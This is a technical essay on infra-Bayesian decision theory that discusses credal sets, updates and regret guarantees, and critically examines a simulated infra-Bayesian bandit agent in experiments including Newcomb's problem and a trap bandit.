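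Matolcsi acknowledges that the guarantees require little. In one of his examples, an agent predicts a sequence of bits that is, say, 1 at every square-free position (one whose number is not divisible by any square above 1) and 0 elsewhere. Every fourth bit is therefore 0. Suppose the agent's hypotheses include the law that every fourth bit is 0 and the others may be anything. Under that law Murphy can make all the other guesses wrong, so the best policy gets a quarter of the bits right, and an agent with low regret must do at least about that well on the real sequence. It can do so by always guessing 1, which gets every fourth bit wrong but is right about 61% of the time, since about 61% of positions are square-free. Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this. Kosoy replied that the total is what matters, and that a wrong guess on a fourth bit might make other bits easier to guess.

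The problem is worse when events go better for the agent than any of its laws can explain. An agent that knows only that hot stoves burn may touch one on an unexpectedly lucky day, because low regret under its laws then requires almost nothing of it. Matolcsi considered adding laws that cap the average loss from everything else. A cap over any fixed number of turns fails if good and bad runs keep getting longer, and a cap over the agent's whole life would have to depend on its discount factor, which the definition of learnability forbids.

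Offsets would not fix either problem. Both come from judging a policy by its total loss under each law, which would still be the standard if the laws used general infradistributions.

### The topology that remains

adamShimi cuts histories off after n steps, which turns the theory into linear algebra and keeps nearly everything about mass and offset.

In adamShimi's explanation, upper completion adds points with more measure and more expected utility, but the completion of (δ₀, 0) also contains (0, 1), which has less measure. adamShimi also asks readers to accept the compactness condition on minimal points as a mathematical convenience, and admits to not knowing where it matters. The condition matters even with one outcome, where it excludes h(t) = √t.

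Gelb keeps the infinite histories. The main text of the third part uses total variation to measure the distance between credal sets, then states that a law's credal set varies continuously with the policy. In *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025), Gelb proves this using the weak topology instead. The statement would be false under total variation, as the earlier example of policies that differ only in the distant future shows, so a reader who skips the proofs could assume the wrong distance.

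### What readers asked

In 2023 Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a more mathematical account. One reader, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, asked whether it would be enough to keep a convex set of distributions, eliminate any that turn out to be impossible, and choose by the minimum expected value over the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong in the way that "a quantum computer checks all the possible answers in parallel" is wrong, but could not say why. Nobody explained what this shorter version left out. Another reader pressed for a plain explanation and got an offer to write something about the motivation, since the foundations had changed.

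In the lost phone example, neither guess made the light impossible, so the short version eliminates neither. The agent learns nothing from the light, and looking in either place is still worth 0.1. If the agent also applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, it does learn, but it can then abandon its plan, as the three-colour urn showed. The short version is right only for choosing a complete plan in advance.

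A reader's summary of the motivation fared better in the same discussion. The reader described someone who would bet on rain at 9 to 1 and against rain at 1 to 3, but would take neither side at odds between these. These odds correspond to a credal set in which the chance of rain runs from 10% to 25%. Someone replied that the summary was approximately correct as motivation. That is true, but the summary covers only the belief and the refusal to bet.

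Another reader of the original posts asked for a worked example of an update. The reader described a train whose position might follow any of three bell curves, N(0, 1), N(1, 10) and N(4, 6), and asked whether one updates a measure for each curve. Someone correctly replied that the infra-Bayesian update is not equivalent to updating every distribution in the set, and that updating a credal set generally produces something that is no longer a credal set, but did not work through the example.

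Suppose the second number in each curve is its variance, and an instrument with an error variance of 1 reads 4. The update gives these results.

| Original mean and variance | New mean | Mass with g = 0 | Mass and offset with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 and 0.97 |
| 1 and 10 | 3.73 | 15.5 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 29.2 | 1 and 0 |

Each curve has exactly the shape Bayes' rule would give it, so the reader's guess was close. Elementwise conditioning would keep only that shape and discard the last two columns.

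Gelb's readers instead had trouble with the prior over laws. One asked what could justify assigning probabilities to hypotheses if the truth lies outside the agent's hypothesis space. The answer was that the space probably contains a law that describes the truth coarsely. One could start with a prior that favours simple but intractable hypotheses, then replace each with a tractable law that omits some of its detail.

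### Whether the heavier machinery is needed

In a critical review of the whole programme in 2023, Matolcsi advised newcomers to attempt the underlying problems themselves before spending months on the measure theory, because he had found few results that justified the effort. In a later exchange he separated "internal" results, which interest people already using the theory, from "external" ones, which answer questions others had already asked. He counted the theorems about repeated choices among actions as internal and the treatment of Newcomb's problem as external. Kosoy objected that the original question was how to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, so a regret bound for a toy problem may be a necessary step towards an answer. She was comfortable with a long period of internal results.

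Newcomb's problem also shows Matolcsi's own simplification most clearly. In his version, if Murphy leaves the box empty and the agent one-boxes anyway, a law cancels all the agent's losses. He found this "kind of hacky", though less so with measures in place of probability distributions, and a reader asked why measures should help. A commenter on the review objected more strongly that giving a case infinite reward so that it is never the worst case is no better than crossing it out by hand.

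Kosoy answered that general contributions make the special reward unnecessary. This makes the model tidier but doesn't change its decisions, because missing probability is equivalent to an extra outcome with no loss. Her main reply was that an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game satisfies pseudocausality. The commenter was not persuaded, and expected a good agent to solve the remaining cases too.

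Kosoy has questioned how much depends on the update rule. One explanation of the theory on the forum presented the rule as necessary for guarantees in worlds too complex for the agent to model. Its writer had forgotten why one cannot just update every distribution, and Kosoy replied that doing so causes dynamic inconsistency. But she doubted that the guarantees required the rule, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. She did not know which infradistributions those algorithms would need. Her work on physical reasoning suggested cohomogeneous beliefs, which are broader than credal sets, while her early results on learning suggested a class narrower than credal sets.

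## A finite infra-Bayesian agent in simulation

Building a working agent is another way to find out which parts of the theory affect decisions. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues from the SPAR research programme published what they present as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state, so one decision never changes the options at the next. Three of their four experiments use bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot-machine arms. A pull normally gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Regret is how much less reward the agent gets than someone who knew the true environment would have.

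### How the program stores a belief

The program stores a belief as a finite list of a-measures, the extreme minimal points, together with a "world model" that determines how to represent a measure. For a single arm, the order of past results doesn't matter, so the world model reduces the history to the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. A measure is then a list of possible reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and the probability of a particular history is

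Σ cᵢ pᵢᴿ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

Suppose the arm pays with probability 0.3 or 0.7, the two values start with equal weight, and 7 of the first 10 pulls pay. After those pulls, 0.7 is about 30 times as probable as 0.3, and the next pull pays with probability 0.69. With several arms, the program keeps a separate pair of numbers for each, which works as long as results on one arm carry no information about the others.

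There are two ways to combine beliefs. A weighted mixture takes every possible selection of one a-measure from each belief and averages each selection using prior weights. A Knightian mixture merges the beliefs' lists of a-measures without weights, so the worst case ranges over all the entries. A weighted mixture can grow quickly. Ten beliefs with two a-measures each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, compared with at most 20 in a Knightian mixture.

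The program updates as in the three-colour urn, with the off-event payoff g set equal to f, the payoff the agent is evaluating. Before renormalisation, the updated a-measure gives f the value

λμ(Lf) + [b + λμ((1 − L)f)] = λμ(f) + b,

which is what it gave f before the observation. The update only moves part of that value from the measure into the offset.

The update is also linear before renormalisation, so mixtures stay mixtures, as they did with Kirchner's two curves. Renormalisation then shifts and rescales all the entries together. Neither step creates new extreme points, so the program needs to update only the stored list. An entry can become redundant, though. When yellow pays nothing in the three-colour urn, a belief with two extreme points needs only one after the agent hears "not yellow".

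### Matching a Bayesian agent

The first experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The second arm is always better, but the margin varies. Both agents start with a uniform prior over the same grid of reward probabilities, and the infra-Bayesian agent puts the whole prior into one a-measure. With matched random seeds, the two agents' regret and choice probabilities are identical.

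This is a useful check that the program applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it cannot detect a mistake in the offset. With only one a-measure, the offset cancels, as it did for a single distribution in the urn. If the program had added the wrong number to the offset, it would then have subtracted the same number. The check also doesn't test whether the program finds the worst case correctly, since the list has only one entry.

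### Two arms with known limits

In the second experiment, each arm's chance of paying may change before every pull. The agent doesn't know how the chances change, only that the first arm's lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so it always pulls the second arm, as would an agent with a credal set. Past results don't narrow down the next pair of chances, so this experiment tests worst-case choice but not the update or the offset.

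Each Bayesian rival is certain of one corner of the square of possible pairs. For example, one certain of (0.7, 0.4) always pulls the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the square would choose the second arm too, since the average chances are 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that a Bayesian needs a prior, and the limits alone don't determine one.

They report that the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret, and the difference can be calculated from the limits. Always pulling the second arm gives a regret of at most 0.3 per pull, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. Always pulling the first gives at most 0.5, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. But maximin doesn't minimise worst-case regret. An agent that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 and the first with probability 3/8 would have an average regret of at most 0.1875 per pull, though its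 guaranteed average reward would be 0.3625 instead of 0.4.

The agent stays with the second arm even if the first has given higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. However, a learner can guard against such an adversary without ignoring the evidence. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews results on adversarial bandits, where rewards may depend on the entire history. With finitely many arms, a learner can limit its total shortfall against the best single arm to order √N over N pulls.

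The second arm always has at least a 0.4 chance of giving a reward, so this learner's long-run average reward is at least 0.4. If the first arm keeps giving a reward with probability 0.7, the learner's average approaches 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian agent's could stay at 0.4. Strict maximin still favours never switching, because exploring could slightly reduce the worst-case reward. Over many pulls, however, never switching avoids only a small loss and could forgo a large amount of reward.

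### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

The third experiment puts 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

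p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with accuracy 0.5 guesses at random. The opaque box adds 10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, and the transparent box adds 1 whenever the agent two-boxes. The expected reward is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The expected reward rises with p when α is above 11/20 = 0.55 and falls when α is below it. The agent should therefore always one-box above this threshold, for an expected reward of 10α, and always two-box below it, for 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected reward of 5.5. The simulated agent switched at this threshold and earned the optimal reward on both sides of it. With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than chance would be enough to make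 one-boxing optimal.

The calculation doesn't take a minimum. The program also leaves the agent's measures unchanged, because the world model already includes the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and the agent has nothing to learn. The experiment does test the choice among whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. An agent that followed causal decision theory would two-box at every accuracy, and at an accuracy of 0.9 it would earn 2 instead of 9.

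Aryal and colleagues say their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas an evidential agent does so while misunderstanding the causal structure. But the programmers wrote the causal structure into the world model, and any agent that used this model to maximise expected reward over policies would also one-box. The experiment also doesn't use the harder method described earlier, in which the prediction is left unspecified and contradictions remove probability.

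They also report optimal results for two related problems, a coordination game and Death in Damascus. In Death in Damascus, an agent flees to one of two cities, and Death waits in the one where it expects the agent to go. If Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent, an agent that picks the first city with probability p escapes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2. The program can find such a policy because its candidates include randomised policies with probabilities on a grid. If the best probability falls between two grid points, the program finds only an approximation.

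### A bandit with a trap

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the full theory, because the agent learns from observations and faces Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent starts with even odds on which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is trapped and occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

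The infra-Bayesian agent has one a-measure for safe worlds and one for risky worlds, and does not weight them. The Bayesian agents it is compared with give the risky world a prior probability of 99% or 1%. Some are greedy, meaning they always take the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. The top five rows of the table come from a setting where 99% of worlds are risky, and the bottom three from one where 1% are.

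| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Wrong pulls this implies, out of 100 | 95th-percentile regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 1 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 9.6 | 1 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 28.8 | 3 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 609.6 | 63.5 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 595.2 | 62 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
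| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 99 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.6 | 4 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The fourth column follows from the payoffs. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm's expected payoff per pull is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. In a safe world, the wrong arm yields 0.4 less per pull than the right one.

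Regret counts the expected loss from each pull, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6, so a median regret of 9.6 means that the agent pulled that arm once and then avoided it. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe, which arrives within 100 pulls in about 63% of runs. Its regret is highest in runs without a catastrophe because it never stops pulling the trapped arm, and 100 pulls give a regret of 960.

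In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more and then pulls the other one. It does this 99 times out of 100 in the median run, because the better arm might be trapped. One step of the calculation shows how. Suppose the agent tries arm 1 first and receives a reward of 1. The probability that arm 1 is the better-paying arm rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the expected rewards for the next pull become:

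| | If the world is safe | If the world is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.58 | −6.42 |
| Arm 2 | 0.42 | −2.58 |

The risky world is the worst case for both arms, so the agent switches to arm 2. A reward counts against an arm because it suggests that arm is the trapped one.

The agent learns here through Bayes' rule inside each a-measure. Both a-measures gave the observed reward a probability of 1/2, so their masses stay equal. If the reward on this pull is taken as the off-event payoff, the catastrophe that didn't happen adds 0.005 × (−1,000) = −5 to the risky a-measure's offset before renormalisation, and nothing to the safe one's. The risky a-measure already gave the lower value for both arms, and the offset only lowers it further, so elementwise conditioning would lead to the same choice. Testing the offset requires a problem in which off-event payoffs can change which a-measure is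 the worst, as the payoff on yellow does in the three-colour urn.

The comparison also depends on the choice of priors. Suppose a greedy Bayesian knows which arm pays more and assigns probability a to the risky world. It values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10a, so it avoids that arm whenever a is above 4%. The two priors in the experiment lie on either side of this threshold. A Bayesian with even odds on safe and risky would value the better-paying arm at −4.3 and avoid it, just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. It would keep avoiding that arm even in a safe world, because pulling the lower-paying arm gives no information about the trap.

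When risk really is rare, caution increases average regret, even after allowing for catastrophes. A greedy Bayesian that chooses the arm with the higher reward until a catastrophe occurs has an expected regret of about 609 in a risky world. If 1% of worlds are risky, this adds about 6 to its average regret, while the infra-Bayesian agent has a regret of nearly 40 in almost every run.

### Regret against the truth and against a guarantee

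Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret remains linear, growing in proportion to the number of pulls. In the trap bandit, it loses 0.4 per pull for as long as a safe world lasts. Most of the theory, including Kosoy's work on bandits, instead measures regret against the maximin value, so a learner only has to match what the true hypothesis guarantees.

The agent in the second experiment has no regret by that standard, because its expected reward never falls below the guarantee of 0.4 per pull. In the trap bandit, if "safe or risky" counts as a single hypothesis, the guarantee is 0.3 per pull once the agent knows which arm is which, and the agent meets it by pulling the lower-paying arm. Behaviour that has linear regret against the true environment can therefore have no regret against the guarantee.

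The guarantee becomes more demanding if safe and risky are two separate hypotheses that the agent should learn to tell apart. The guarantee in a safe world would then be 0.7 per pull. Appel and Kosoy measure how hard such learning is with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. In its definition, the learner first chooses probabilities for its actions. An opponent then chooses a prior over hypotheses to make the learner's regret large, but the hypotheses' predictions for those actions must stay close, on average, to a reference model's.

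If the reference model is the risky world and the learner pulls only the lower-paying arm, the opponent can choose the safe world, which predicts exactly the same results for that arm. The learner then loses 0.4 per pull. Only pulling the better-paying arm can distinguish the two hypotheses, and the learner loses 9.6 on each of those pulls if the world is risky.

Whether it is worthwhile to find out which world the agent is in depends on how long it will play. An agent that pulls the arm with the higher usual reward until the first catastrophe loses an average of about 960 over roughly 100 pulls in a risky world, and gains 0.4 per pull in a safe one. A Bayesian that plans ahead and considers the two worlds equally likely would therefore take the risk if it expected more than about 2,400 pulls. An agent that plans for the worse of the two worlds would never take the risk, regardless of the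 number of pulls.

The agents in the simulation don't plan ahead in this way. The infra-Bayesian agent is greedy, so it chooses the arm that currently looks best and explores only as a side effect. Kosoy's algorithm builds on UCB, which gives each arm an optimistic estimate and picks the arm with the highest. The learner then either does well because the estimate was right or gains information that narrows its uncertainty. She proved an upper bound on this algorithm's regret for certain classes of hypotheses, but no comparable bound exists for the greedy agent.

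### What the program leaves out

The program handles only finite outcomes, nonnegative a-measures and small hypothesis spaces. Leaving out signed measures is harmless for computing lower expectations, as explained earlier, but the other restrictions limit which problems the agent can face. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems. Function approximation means estimating values with something like a neural network instead of storing them exactly. Large hypothesis classes are difficult partly because weighted mixtures can multiply the number of a-measures.

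Decisions over several steps raise a similar difficulty. In the second experiment, the program can treat every pull as the same small problem. If it had to describe a whole sequence of T pulls of the second arm, it would need 2ᵀ extreme sequences even if the adversary's choices didn't depend on the past, because the adversary could choose a chance of 0.4 or 0.8 for each pull. Ten pulls would need 1,024 sequences, and 20 pulls would need more than a million.

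Theory offers ways to avoid this when the problem has enough structure. The Markov decision processes with credal sets in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, so the agent doesn't need to list sequences. The series also connects these processes to stochastic games and gives known regret bounds.

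Aryal and colleagues say that some of their planned work is under way, and they give priority to multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty. Such problems could finally test the offset, because an agent would have to carry out a plan after learning that it would not receive some of the payoffs it had counted on.
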